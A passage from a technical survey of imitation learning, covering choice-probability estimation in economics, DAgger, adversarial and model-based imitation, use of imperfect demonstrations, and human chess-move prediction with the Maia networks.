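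Copying the majority action of the nearest recorded cells did about as well as the demonstrator throughout. (The score of 0.63 is higher than the optimal demonstrator's, so it may be a chance result or a misprint.) Boularias and Chaib-draa explain that the grid has no obstacles, so neighbouring cells often have the same best action. This evidence alone would give little reason to infer a reward.

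The results were different on two simulated racetracks, where the state includes the car's speed as well as its position. Two neighbouring states can require different actions, for example if the car is about to leave the road in only one of them. The nearest-neighbour method performed poorly, while the bootstrapped margin method was nearly optimal on both tracks. The uncorrected method also did well on the first track, where every run began in the same place and the demonstrations covered most of the reachable states. It failed on the second, where the car started in random positions.

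The team also corrected the feature-count estimates in another method. This helped on most of the grids, but the method still failed on the racetracks. It assumes that every feature has a positive weight, so it aimed to maximise every feature, including collisions with obstacles.

### Choice frequencies in economic models

Economists infer preferences from choices in a similar way. They usually assume that a person takes the best action after seeing small random shocks to each action's value, which the researcher can't see. If these shocks are independent and follow a standard extreme-value distribution, the probability of each action has the same exponential form as under maximum entropy. Kang and colleagues explain that the two approaches therefore imply the same rewards, although choices vary because of hidden shocks in one and deliberate randomness in the other.

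A common test case is John Rust's model of a bus company. Each month, a manager decides whether to replace an engine, which costs θ₁, or keep it, which costs θ₂ per unit of accumulated mileage. The manager also considers future costs, because a high-mileage engine will still be expensive next month. A direct approach is to try many pairs of values for θ₁ and θ₂, solve the manager's planning problem for each pair, and keep the pair that makes the recorded choices most likely.

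Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid solving the problem repeatedly. They proved that the probabilities of the actions in a state determine the differences between the actions' values. In the bus model, if p is the probability of replacement at a given mileage, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = value of replacing − value of keeping.

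The estimation has three steps:

1. Count how often the manager replaces engines at each mileage, and how quickly mileage rises.
2. Use these frequencies to calculate the expected future costs of replacing and keeping an engine, as a function of θ₁ and θ₂. When the manager takes an action with probability p, the average shock in its favour is 0.577 − log p, so rare actions tend to have large favourable shocks.
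3. Choose θ₁ and θ₂ so that the calculated differences in value match the observed log-odds as closely as possible.

Hotz and Miller applied this approach to couples' decisions about contraception. One option was sterilisation, which the model treats as permanent. A permanent option simplifies step 2, because the researcher needs choice probabilities for only one period ahead.

The bus model also makes the environment easy to learn. Monthly mileage follows the same distribution whatever the engine's current mileage, so every recorded month helps to estimate the same few probabilities. In the count table of replacement decisions, each month helps to estimate only the probability of replacement at the engine's current mileage.

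### Bias from noisy frequencies

A year later, Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, tested a related method that simulates future choices instead of summing over all possible ones. They generated data from the bus model with 90 mileage categories, so they knew the true parameter values. In one version, with θ₁ set to 8 and θ₂ to 0.09, replacements were very rare, with a probability of about 0.03 percent in the lowest mileage category, 1 percent around the fortieth and 14 percent in the last.

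The table shows average estimates over 100 samples.

| Choice probabilities used for the log-odds | θ₁, 10,000 bus-months | θ₂, 10,000 bus-months | θ₁, 50,000 bus-months | θ₂, 50,000 bus-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 6.51 | 0.066 | 7.58 | 0.083 |
| Frequencies with an added constant | 6.30 | 0.064 | 7.26 | 0.073 |
| Frequencies smoothed across mileages | 7.50 | 0.077 | 7.88 | 0.087 |
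| True probabilities | 7.97 | 0.087 | 7.99 | 0.089 |
| Full solution by maximum likelihood | 8.04 | 0.090 | 8.03 | 0.090 |

With 10,000 bus-months of data, estimates based on observed frequencies were 19 percent too low for the replacement cost and 27 percent too low for the maintenance cost. The error was mostly systematic, since the estimates of θ₁ clustered around the wrong value, with a standard deviation of only 0.27 across samples. The 10,000 observations provide only about 110 per mileage category.

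Zero counts cause part of the problem. A category with no observed replacements has log-odds of minus infinity, so the researchers left it out. Suppose the true replacement rate in a category is 0.1 percent. With 110 observations, about 90 percent of samples contain no replacements, and in the rest the observed rate averages almost 1 percent. The categories that are kept therefore make replacement look too common, and so too cheap.

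Using true probabilities for the log-odds removed nearly all the bias, even though the simulated future choices still relied on observed frequencies. So in this version of the problem, noise in the log-odds caused most of the bias.

Ordinary smoothing did not reliably fix the problem. The standard correction adds half an observation to the counts of both replacements and non-replacements, which keeps the odds finite. But a category with no replacements in 110 months then has an estimated replacement rate of about 0.45 percent, even if the true rate is 0.03 percent. Borrowing information from neighbouring mileages worked better, because the true probabilities change gradually with mileage.

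The same borrowing made the estimates worse when θ₁ was only 2. Engines then rarely reached the twentieth category, and smoothing had to supply estimates for many nearly empty categories. With 10,000 bus-months, the true maintenance cost was 0.090, but smoothing gave 0.046 and observed frequencies gave 0.071. Leaving out everything above the twentieth category gave 0.080 and removed only 58 observations. A policy estimate that works well for typical states can still distort the inferred preferences if the method gives too much weight to poorly estimated states.

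### Replacing the frequencies with predictions

Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, reduce this dependence on the initial frequencies by repeating the estimation:

1. Start with estimated choice probabilities.
2. Assume that the manager will follow them in future, and find the costs that make the recorded choices most likely under the model.
3. Use these costs to predict new choice probabilities for every state.
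4. Replace the old probabilities with the predictions and return to step 2.

The first round is a form of Hotz and Miller's estimator. If the procedure converges, it reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate without solving the full planning problem for every guess. In one set of 500-state tests, it was 7 to 19 times as fast as the usual method.

They tested its accuracy on 500 samples from a bus model with 200 states. The table shows the average absolute error in the maintenance cost, as a percentage of its true value.

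| Observations | Starting probabilities | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Smoothed frequencies | 23.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| 5,000 | Smoothed frequencies | 17.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | Smoothed frequencies | 13.5 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 5,000 | Random numbers | 724 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the second round, which was the first to use choice probabilities predicted by the model. Even starting from random probabilities gave almost the same result by the third round. The recorded choices still enter the likelihood in step 2, so the learner can recover from a useless initial table.

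The corrections work quickly because the manager's current choice is not very sensitive to small mistakes about future choices. If the assumed future policy is optimal, changing it slightly has almost no effect on its value, because that value is at its maximum. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove that this effect is zero to first order. *Pseudo-likelihood Estimation and Bootstrap Inference for Structural Discrete Markov Decision Models* later derived the rate of convergence and explained the improvement in these simulations theoretically.

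However, the simulated managers always behaved as the model assumed. If a real manager replaces engines on a fixed schedule or misjudges future costs, repeating the procedure will make the predictions more consistent with the model, but not necessarily with the manager's behaviour. The grid experiments don't test this problem either, since their demonstrators were optimal. These simulations show how much sparse data worsens the estimates when the behavioural assumption is right, but not how often it is right for people.

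### Fitting behaviour and rewards together

The methods so far need known or estimated transition probabilities, which are hard to obtain when a state has many variables. Kang and colleagues avoid estimating them explicitly. They fit a neural network for Q(s,a) by minimising the average, over recorded decisions, of

−log π(a | s) + 1[a is the anchor] · (r(s,a) + β · E[V(s′)] − Q(s,a))².

The first term is the log loss used in behaviour cloning. It determines the differences between the Q values in a state but not their overall level. The second term applies only when the demonstrator takes the anchor action, whose reward is known, and fixes the level by requiring Q to agree with that reward plus the expected future value.

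A record usually shows only one next state for each decision, and using its value in place of the average would cause a bias. For example, if the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and there is no discounting, the correct average is 5, but comparing it with the single observed value always gives a squared error of 25. A learner that minimises such errors would be biased towards Q functions that assign equal values to next states.

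To remove this bias, Kang and colleagues train a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict the average value of the next state. They subtract its squared prediction error, multiplied by β², from the second term. Their algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q, and then calculates the reward as

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β · ζ(s,a).

The algorithm provably finds the correct Q function, up to a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, if the network can represent the true function and a further technical condition holds. Sufficiently wide networks meet that condition with high probability. In simulations of the bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matched or outperformed existing ones. It was most useful in the large version, where many standard methods became impractical because they had to estimate transition probabilities.

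This approach relaxes the need for a model but doesn't remove the problem of unseen states. The theorem identifies rewards only in states the demonstrator can reach, and a finite record may not include all of those. The network's predictions for states outside the record depend on how it generalises, as with behaviour cloning. By contrast, Abbeel and Ng's learner could act well in unrecorded cells because it was given the outcome of every move and the fact that each region had a single reward.

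Kang and colleagues also note that copying behaviour is easier than finding its reward. Any solution to their full problem minimises the log loss, but minimising the log loss does not necessarily identify the reward. Behaviour cloning is therefore the simpler choice if conditions stay the same and the record covers them well. A reward becomes useful when incentives change. If a company starts paying couriers a bonus for avoiding the bridge, a learner with a correctly anchored reward can add the bonus and recalculate the policy. If the city closes the bridge instead, the learner also needs a model of the changed street network.

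## Experiments with expert queries, environment models and imperfect data

Smoothing, shared structure and inferred rewards all use assumptions to fill gaps in the record. A learner can instead gather information about the missing states by asking the demonstrator what to do there, practising in the environment, or studying runs by other people.

### Asking the demonstrator

A cloned policy makes mistakes that lead to states the demonstrator rarely enters, so further recordings of the demonstrator may not show how to get back. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects answers in the states that the learner actually reaches:

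1. Record some runs by the demonstrator and fit a policy to them.
2. Let the learner act with this policy, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the data and fit a new policy to everything collected so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as behaviour cloning with an added data-collection loop. The learner needs no map or rewards, but the demonstrator must be available throughout training.

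How much the answers help depends on how costly a single mistake is. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max over states, actions and steps of [Q(s, demonstrator's action) − Q(s, a)],

where Q(s,a) is the expected remaining reward after action a if the demonstrator makes all later decisions. If each minute costs a point and the courier can make up for any wrong turn within two minutes, μ is at most 2. In an environment with a trap, μ can be as large as the reward for the whole run.

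The step-by-step replacement argument for tables shows how μ limits the loss if the learner now makes the first decisions in a run and the demonstrator makes the rest. The learner makes each additional decision in a state it reached by itself, and a mistake there adds at most μ to the loss because the demonstrator then takes over. If the learner's error rate in the states it reaches is ε, handing over all H decisions adds at most μHε. With an error rate of 1 percent, 50 steps and μ = 2, that is 1 point. The older cloning bound, εH², allows a loss of 25 points, although its error rate is measured in the demonstrator's states.

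DAgger trains on the states the learner visits, so it can reduce this error rate directly. Foster and colleagues show that DAgger's imitation gap after n runs is at most of order μH log|Π|/n if the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is in Π. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that DAgger's guarantees depend on how well the learner can fit the expert's answers in the states it visits.

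### Why queries can help despite the worst case

Expert queries don't help in Rajaraman and colleagues' trap example, and they may not help much even when recovery is easy. In Foster and colleagues' example with two candidate policies, μ is only 1, yet every learner has a gap of order H/n. Log-loss cloning already has a gap of order H log|Π|/n, so DAgger's bound is better only if μ is well below 1.

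For learners that keep a separate table for each step, Foster and colleagues prove that a log-loss version of DAgger has a gap of order μ log|Π|/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with H log|Π|/n for cloning. With H = 50 steps and μ = 2, DAgger needs about 1/25 as many runs. But most practical learners use one network for all steps, so this advantage can't be the main reason queries help them.

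A more likely reason is that the worst case covers all policy classes, while queries can be very useful for a particular class. Foster and colleagues give an example with only two decisions. The demonstrator makes the first at random in a complicated way, and a simple second decision can correct any mistake in the first. A learner that has only recordings and must choose a policy from Π needs many runs to imitate the first decision. DAgger can get the first decision wrong and quickly learn how to correct it. For example, a courier might choose the first street according to the weather, traffic and mood, but follow a simple rule to reach the depot from any street.

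In another example from Foster and colleagues, one state reveals which policy the demonstrator follows, but the demonstrator never visits it. Neither does DAgger, because it imitates the demonstrator. A learner that deliberately visits this state can identify the policy after a few runs. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

The theorems also assume that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tested DAgger where this assumption is doubtful. Their demonstrators were neural networks, and their learners were 15 kinds of linear formulas, decision trees and small networks, mostly much simpler than the demonstrators. They fitted roughly 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks such as driving a car up a hill, 5,000 for simulated robots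 and 400 for Atari games.

Averaged over tasks and types of policy, DAgger outperformed behaviour cloning on the control tasks and the robots. On Atari, the best method was a variant that gives more weight to states where the worst action would do the most harm. The simple policies almost always matched the demonstrator on the control tasks. On the robots and Atari games, they did worse than the demonstrator on average, even with the best method, so queries didn't fully compensate for what a simple policy can't represent.

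### More labels or better-placed labels

DAgger usually gives the learner more data as well as different data. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates these effects in a task where a robot must retrieve an object from a pile. A teacher labelled states with the right action, and the researchers tested each policy on 511 scenes.

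| Labels | States the teacher labelled | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | Those the teacher reached | 66.7% |
| 26,373 | Those the learner reached | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | Those the teacher reached | 78.8% |
| 111,555 | Both, over three rounds of DAgger | 90.7% |

Collecting four times as many labels in states the teacher visited raised success by 12 percentage points. Keeping the number of labels the same but collecting them in states the learner visited raised it by 21 points. The teacher's runs had only about 13 usable labels each, so the benefit doesn't seem to require long runs.

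DAgger's first round alone brought success to 87.1 percent. The second and third rounds each added about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. These small gains matter when the teacher is a person, because at two seconds per answer, the first round's 31,000 new labels would take 17 hours and all three rounds would take 47.

Experts also find some queries hard to answer. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that repeatedly switching control between the policy and the expert may make the system oscillate, which makes it hard to give good corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and hand back control. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead lets the learner finish each run, then asks only about states unlike those already in the data. This saves time but can miss mistakes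 in states that look familiar.

### Practising against a learned reward

If the demonstrator is no longer available, the learner can practise on its own. Adversarial imitation trains a reward function and a policy in turn:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the reward function so that the demonstrator's runs score higher than the learner's.
3. Improve the policy by trial and error under this reward.
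4. Repeat until no available reward function separates the two by much.

The aim is to find a policy π that minimises the largest value of J(demonstrator, r) − J(π, r) over all reward functions r in a set R. If R contains the true reward, the learner's imitation gap can't be larger than this maximum. Abbeel and Ng used the same idea with a known model of the environment, but here the learner uses practice instead of a model.

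Practice can take extremely long if the learner rarely finds a reward. Suppose a bicycle delivery involves 20 choices between two streets, and only one sequence of choices reaches the depot. A learner that always starts at the beginning may need about a million attempts. If it can start from states in the demonstrations, it can first learn the last choice, then the one before it, and so on, which takes at most 40 attempts. This requires a simulator that can start in any recorded state, or a person to move the bicycle there.

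Resets work less well if the learner can't follow the demonstrator's path, for example because a robot has different joints from the person who controlled it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that efficient practice is impossible in this case without further assumptions, because on some problems every method needs a number of queries or simulated steps proportional to the number of candidate policies, which can reach 2^H.

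They therefore introduce a measure, ε_Π, of how much improvement the policy class misses. Take any policy the learner might have and any reward in R. In each state the demonstrator visits, find the action that would improve the policy most. ε_Π is the average benefit of these actions minus the most that a single policy in Π could gain, in the worst case over current policies and rewards. With unlimited demonstrations, the gap after n rounds is at most

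H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H√(log|R|/n),

where ε is the error in training the policy. More practice can reduce the second and third terms but not the first. If each step earns at most one point, ε_Π has to be well below 1 for this bound to be informative. With 50 steps and ε_Π = 0.02, the first term is 1 point.

The experiments show that the best states to start practice from aren't always the demonstrator's. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze in which the demonstrator's route was blocked. Among the methods that involved practice, only the one that started from states on another route, recorded by a different policy, solved the maze. In an open maze, starting from the short demonstrations worked about as well as starting from all of them, while starting from the long ones failed.

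Using other runs only as starting points has the advantage that the learner doesn't treat the actions in them as good. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that such runs help if they cover the demonstrator's states well enough, but the condition is strict. With 100 recorded decisions from the demonstrator, 10,000 from someone else, 5,000 candidate policies and 5,000 candidate rewards, the guarantee requires the other person to visit every state at least 72 percent as often as the demonstrator does. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, because their method also helped in tests where the demonstrator and learner had different bodies and could hardly have shared any states.

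### Practising in a learned model

A learner can practise less in the real environment if it learns a model of it. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyses a method that keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the highest. The method then plans with the most favourable of these models, which makes it more likely to try actions whose effects are still uncertain.

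The number of demonstrations this method needs depends on log|R| instead of log|Π|. If the total reward is at most 1 and its variance is σ², the method needs on the order of

σ² log|R|/ε² + log|R|/ε

demonstrations for a gap of ε. Cloning a deterministic demonstrator needs on the order of log|Π|/ε. With 1,000 candidate rewards, one table for 1,000 states and four actions, σ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 140 demonstrations compared with 14,000, leaving out constants. The practice runs come on top of this, and their number grows with the complexity of the environment.

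Cloning can still be better when the demonstrator follows a simple deterministic policy in a very random environment. Cloning only has to match actions, whereas adversarial imitation has to match how often the demonstrator reaches each state, and chance makes those frequencies hard to estimate. In the example above, cloning needs fewer demonstrations once the required gap is below about 0.05 percent.

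In simulation, the model-based method had its largest advantage on the hardest task, a running humanoid. With 64 demonstrations, it scored 5,816, close to the demonstrator's 5,885, while an adversarial method without a model scored 2,014 and cloning scored 343. On two simpler tasks, the adversarial methods scored about the same with or without a model, but the model reduced the practice needed from 210,000 steps to 60,000 on one task and from 320,000 to 120,000 on the other. On one of these tasks, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced it from 4,170 to 705. This fits the idea that rewards can be simpler than policies.

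*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier method, MILO, which needs no practice in the real environment. MILO fits a model of the environment to a large record of someone else's behaviour, then runs adversarial imitation inside that model. A penalty discourages the policy from going where the model is unreliable. When the states and actions are stored in a table, the penalty is roughly H√(|S|/N(s,a)), up to a maximum of 2H, so rarely tried actions get larger penalties. With neural networks, the penalty is the disagreement between several models. The guarantee for the learned policy depends on the model's accuracy only in the states and actions of the demonstrator.

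Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots, using a million recorded steps from policies that earned 25 to 66 percent of the demonstrator's reward. With very few steps from the demonstrator, MILO came close to the demonstrator's level on three robots and outperformed cloning on all five. Its performance depended heavily on the coverage of the recorded steps. When these came from worse policies, which earned about 25 percent of the demonstrator's reward, MILO still reached 99 percent of the demonstrator's score on one robot but fell from 96 to 1 percent on another.

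Such a penalty also prevents the learner from discovering useful ways back to the demonstrator's path. In *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), the learner instead explores uncertain states if its model predicts that it can return from them to behaviour like the demonstrator's.

### Pooling other people's runs

Runs by less skilled people may be the easiest extra data to collect. If other couriers have passed junction C, adding their trips fills the empty row. But the same trips can make rows that were already correct less accurate. If the demonstrator turned left on all 10 visits to a junction and other couriers turned right on all 90 of theirs, the pooled table gives a left turn a probability of only 10 percent.

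Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, calculate this trade-off for a deterministic demonstrator and a separate table for each step. Write B for the usual tabular bound with N_E runs from the demonstrator alone, |S|H²/N_E. Let η be the demonstrator's share of the pooled runs, and let Δ be the reward by which the other people fall short of the demonstrator. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the pooled table is

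η·B + (1 − η)·Δ.

This is a weighted average, so pooling improves the bound only if Δ is less than B, meaning that the other people must do better than the guarantee for a learner trained on the demonstrator alone. With 1,000 states, 50 steps and 250,000 runs from the demonstrator, B is 10 points. Adding nine times as many runs by other people lowers the bound to 5.5 if they earn 5 points less than the demonstrator, but raises it to 19 if they earn 20 points less. Li and colleagues prove that in the worst case the bias term (1 − η)Δ is unavoidable for a pooled table.

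Importance weighting tries to remove this bias by giving each recorded decision the weight

w(s,a) = (demonstrator's frequency of s and a) / (pooled frequency of s and a).

Li and colleagues estimate this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's decisions from the pooled ones. If the classifier assigns probability c to a decision being the demonstrator's, its weight is c/(1 − c).

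Li and colleagues prove that if the classifier is itself a table, the result is identical to cloning the demonstrator alone. At the junction with 100 visits, such a classifier correctly gives the right turns a weight of zero. But it also gives zero weight to every decision at C, because the demonstrator has no recorded visits there. For the classifier to help, it has to use features that let it recognise a good decision in a new state. If those features separate good decisions from bad ones clearly enough, the gap falls to order |S|H²/(N_E + N_S/κ), where N_S is the number of other runs and κ is the largest ratio, across the demonstrator's decisions, of how often the demonstrator makes a decision to how often the other people make it. With κ = 10, a thousand other runs count as much in this bound as a hundred from the demonstrator.

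The team tested this on four simulated robots and five Atari games. In one condition, the extra data came from the demonstrator program's training history. In the other, some of the extra data had random or corrupted actions. The table shows average scores on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

| Extra data | Demonstrator only | Pooled | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
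| Robots, training history | 38 | 92 | 94 |
| Robots, some corrupted actions | 38 | 35 | 69 |
| Atari, training history | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Atari, some corrupted actions | 32 | 27 | 36 |

When the extra data was good, pooling worked about as well as weighting. When its actions were corrupted, pooling did slightly worse than using no extra data, while weighting still helped.

### Choosing actions by where they lead

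A poor driver's decision can be useful even if the demonstrator would never have made it. Someone who is lost may turn onto a road that the demonstrator knows well. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, select such decisions by their results:

1. Train a classifier to recognise states that the demonstrator visits.
2. Find these states in the other people's runs.
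3. Keep the last K decisions before each of them.
4. Copy the demonstrator in familiar states, and the selected decisions elsewhere.

The learner here copies a route that somebody has already taken, whereas Ponnambalam and colleagues' taxi, which also returned to recorded states, had to plan its route.

Yue and colleagues prove a bound for a simple case in which the demonstrator is optimal, moves are deterministic, and extra data shows how to get from starting states to the demonstrator's states in one step. Suppose the demonstrations miss 20 percent of starting states on average, the extra data misses 5 percent, and both miss the same 1 percent. If starting states differ in value by at most 2 points, a 50-step run loses at most about 1.8 points on average, while a learner that acts arbitrarily after an unseen start could lose 10.

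They compared the methods on 21 tasks, each with 1 to 25 demonstrations and 1,000 poor runs. Selecting by resulting state did best on 20 of the tasks. The table shows five tasks, again with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 100.

| Task | Demonstrator only | Pooled | Weighted | Selected by result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −16 | 31 | 27 | 63 |
| Hopper | 17 | 8 | 73 | 69 |
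| Hammering with a robot hand | 5 | 0 | 4 | 51 |
| Medium-sized maze | 0 | 0 | 6 | 65 |
| Lifting a block, from images | 49 | 29 | 57 | 90 |

The advantage was largest in tasks such as the maze, where a robot that leaves the demonstrated path must find a way back. Weighting favours decisions that resemble the demonstrator's, so it discards many of these return routes. Step 4 was also essential, because training became unstable and ineffective when the team let the selected decisions influence familiar states too.

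The method fails if the other people never reach the demonstrator's states. It can also select poor actions when returning to a familiar state is a detour, because it has no reward for comparing routes.

### Choosing a remedy by its cost

| Remedy | What it needs besides demonstrations | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A demonstrator who answers questions during training | Expert time, poor corrections |
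| Adversarial imitation | The real environment or a simulator | Many failed attempts |
| Resets | A simulator that can start in chosen states | Starting points the learner can't use |
| MILO | Other runs that cover the demonstrator's behaviour | Errors in the learned model |
| Weighting or selection | Other runs that overlap with the demonstrator's | Bias from other people's habits |

DAgger is most attractive when the demonstrator is a program whose answers take almost no effort to obtain, as in Kohler and colleagues' tests. With a human demonstrator, practice may take less effort than queries if failures are harmless. The simulated humanoid needed about 90,000 practice steps, which would take a robot making 20 decisions per second only 75 minutes, but the falls might break a real humanoid. Training on old data requires neither expert queries nor practice, and a few test runs can show whether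 it has made the policy worse.

The choice is different when the goal is to predict the demonstrator, because practice and return routes can teach a learner to act well in a new state but don't show what the demonstrator would do there. Queries can show this if the courier's answers match what they would do on the road. However, DAgger mostly queries states that follow the learner's own mistakes, and a predictor rarely needs those. Other couriers' runs can fill rows the predictor does need, but a small Δ is no longer enough to make pooling safe, because two couriers can be equally fast and still take different streets.

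## Evidence from chess games and hospital records

In most experiments so far, the demonstrator was a program or a person recording examples for a robot. Chess games and hospital records instead contain decisions that people made for their own reasons. Chess databases record the whole board throughout millions of games, so researchers can measure how often states recur and how well a policy predicts people's moves. Hospital datasets are smaller and less complete, and researchers often use them to estimate how well a new treatment policy would work.

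### How often chess positions recur

White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies. Even if players considered only three moves in each position, there would be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences after ten moves each. Different sequences can lead to the same position, but not often enough for a database to cover all the positions that result.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, compared 10,000 games from the website Lichess with 9.95 million others, which contain 680 million positions. Only 22.5 percent of the positions in the 10,000 games also occurred in the larger set. A table of positions built from the larger set would therefore have no entry for 77.5 percent of the positions in a new game. If the table were indexed by the full sequence of moves instead, it would have no entry for 82.8 percent.

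The same counts show when a game stops matching any recorded game. A sequence of moves can match a recorded one only if all its earlier moves match too, so a game's matches run unbroken from the starting position. There were about 12 matches per game, including the starting position, so the average game became new after about 11 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), out of an average of 69.

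Shorter keys recur more often. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses the few preceding moves as the key and predicts the next move with a separate n-gram model for each of seven skill levels. But the same few moves can occur in very different positions, and a model then makes the same prediction for all of them.

### Predicting the next human move

Neural networks avoid empty rows by sharing parameters across positions. Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) is a network trained on Lichess games that takes the current board and both players' skill levels and gives a probability for every move. Its top choice was the move played in 53.3 percent of test positions, compared with 51.4 percent for the best earlier Maia network. Leela and Stockfish, two engines designed to win, reached at most 44.5 and 40.4 percent, even though they play far better than the people they were predicting.

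Maia-2 also gave better probabilities. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best earlier model. On average, its predictions were about as uncertain as a uniform guess among four moves. A uniform guess among 30 legal moves would have a perplexity of 30.

The original Maia used a separate network for each range of skill, which is like keeping a separate table for each group of players. Its predictions could therefore jump from one range to the next. If players improve gradually, the predicted probability of the correct move should rise steadily with skill. Tang and colleagues found that it did so in 27 percent of sampled positions for Maia-2, but only 1 percent for the original.

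*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer network, Maia-3, matched 57.1 percent of players' moves in a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent. The test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game because models can easily memorise them. Most of the remaining positions were probably new to the network, so it must have learned patterns that carry over to unseen states.

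Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input. The current position is enough to determine the legal moves, apart from some rules about draws, but Monroe and colleagues point out that players' earlier moves may reveal their plans. The comparison doesn't show how much this history helps, because Maia-3 also has a different design and trained on fast "blitz" games like those in the test, whereas the Maia-2 paper focuses on slower games.

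No model could reach 100 percent, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position.

### A few games by one player

A typical player has far too few games for a personal table, and even adjusting a trained network to one person used to take a lot of data. Researchers needed about 5,000 games per player to improve the original Maia's predictions this way, and with 1,000 games the predictions got worse. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games.

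Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, present a method called Maia4All that borrows from similar players:

1. Choose "prototype" players at every skill level who have long records.
2. Train Maia-2 further on their games, giving each prototype a separate embedding, which is a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions.
3. Train a second network to recognise which prototypes a new player resembles.
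4. Start the new player's embedding at a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings.
5. Adjust only this embedding to fit the new player's moves.

The team tested this on 110 new players, using the last 2,048 recorded positions for each. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly.

| Games by the player | Maia-2, unadjusted | Maia-2, adjusted directly | Maia4All |
|---|---|---|---|
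| 20 | 51.46 | 51.89 | 53.22 |
| 50 | 51.46 | 51.93 | 53.34 |
| 200 | 51.46 | 51.96 | 53.48 |
| 500 | 51.46 | 51.95 | 53.65 |

Maia4All gained 1.8 percentage points with 20 games, and another 480 games added only 0.4. One reason may be that a single embedding can't capture everything about a player. Letting the whole network change helped only when there was enough data, raising accuracy to 53.95 percent with 500 games but lowering it to 52.97 percent with 20.

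The same 20 games are enough to identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89 percent accuracy. Identifying a player is much easier than predicting their moves because it can combine weak clues from about 800 decisions. A player's style may therefore be recognisable even if it makes little difference to any single move.

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) gave each of 16 chess champions a separate embedding in Maia-2 and left the rest of the network unchanged. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. Adjusting Maia-2 directly produced a similarly small gain in the Maia4All tests, so the lack of training on prototypes may explain part of the difference.

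When the team also let the program search ahead, its accuracy at predicting the next move fell to 26.3 percent, but its overall mix of moves became more like the champion's. They measured this similarity by sorting moves into cells on a two-dimensional map and comparing how often each cell occurs. A program can do well on this measure while playing the right kinds of moves at the wrong times. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also caution that search may simply smooth the distribution.

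Search sometimes improves prediction. *Matilda* (2026) combines a human-move model with a separate search and reports gains for players rated above 2,800. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every test decision that repeated a move the same player had made in the same position in a training game. The gains stayed about the same, at 3.8 percent for players rated 2,800 to 2,900 and 24 percent for those above 3,000, although the group above 3,000 had only 43 players.

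### The claim of a 25 percent improvement

In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) describe the state of play by how far a player has followed textbook advice, such as controlling the centre and castling early. This is a sensible way to link unseen positions to familiar ones. They also claim a 25 percent improvement over Maia with only 5,000 games, but their comparison with Maia doesn't support this.

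Their model takes one candidate move at a time and predicts whether the player chose it. The researchers balanced the data so that chosen and rejected moves were equally common, so random guessing scores 50 percent. The model scored 80 to 84 percent. They report scores of 47 to 53 percent for Maia, which are in line with how often it usually picks the exact move from all legal ones. Random guessing among 30 moves would score about 3 percent on that task.

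A model can score high on the yes/no task and low on the harder one. Suppose a model is right 82 percent of the time about both chosen and rejected moves, and there are 30 legal moves. It will accept the chosen move 82 percent of the time, along with about five of the other 29. If its errors are independent and it picks at random among the moves it accepts, it will pick the chosen move only about 15 percent of the time. A model that ranks its candidates could do better, but the yes/no score doesn't show how much better.

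Skidanov and colleagues also tried to predict the probability of each move but could not match Maia. The study covers only intermediate players' openings, where positions recur most often, so it provides little evidence about unseen positions.

### Language models on unfamiliar boards

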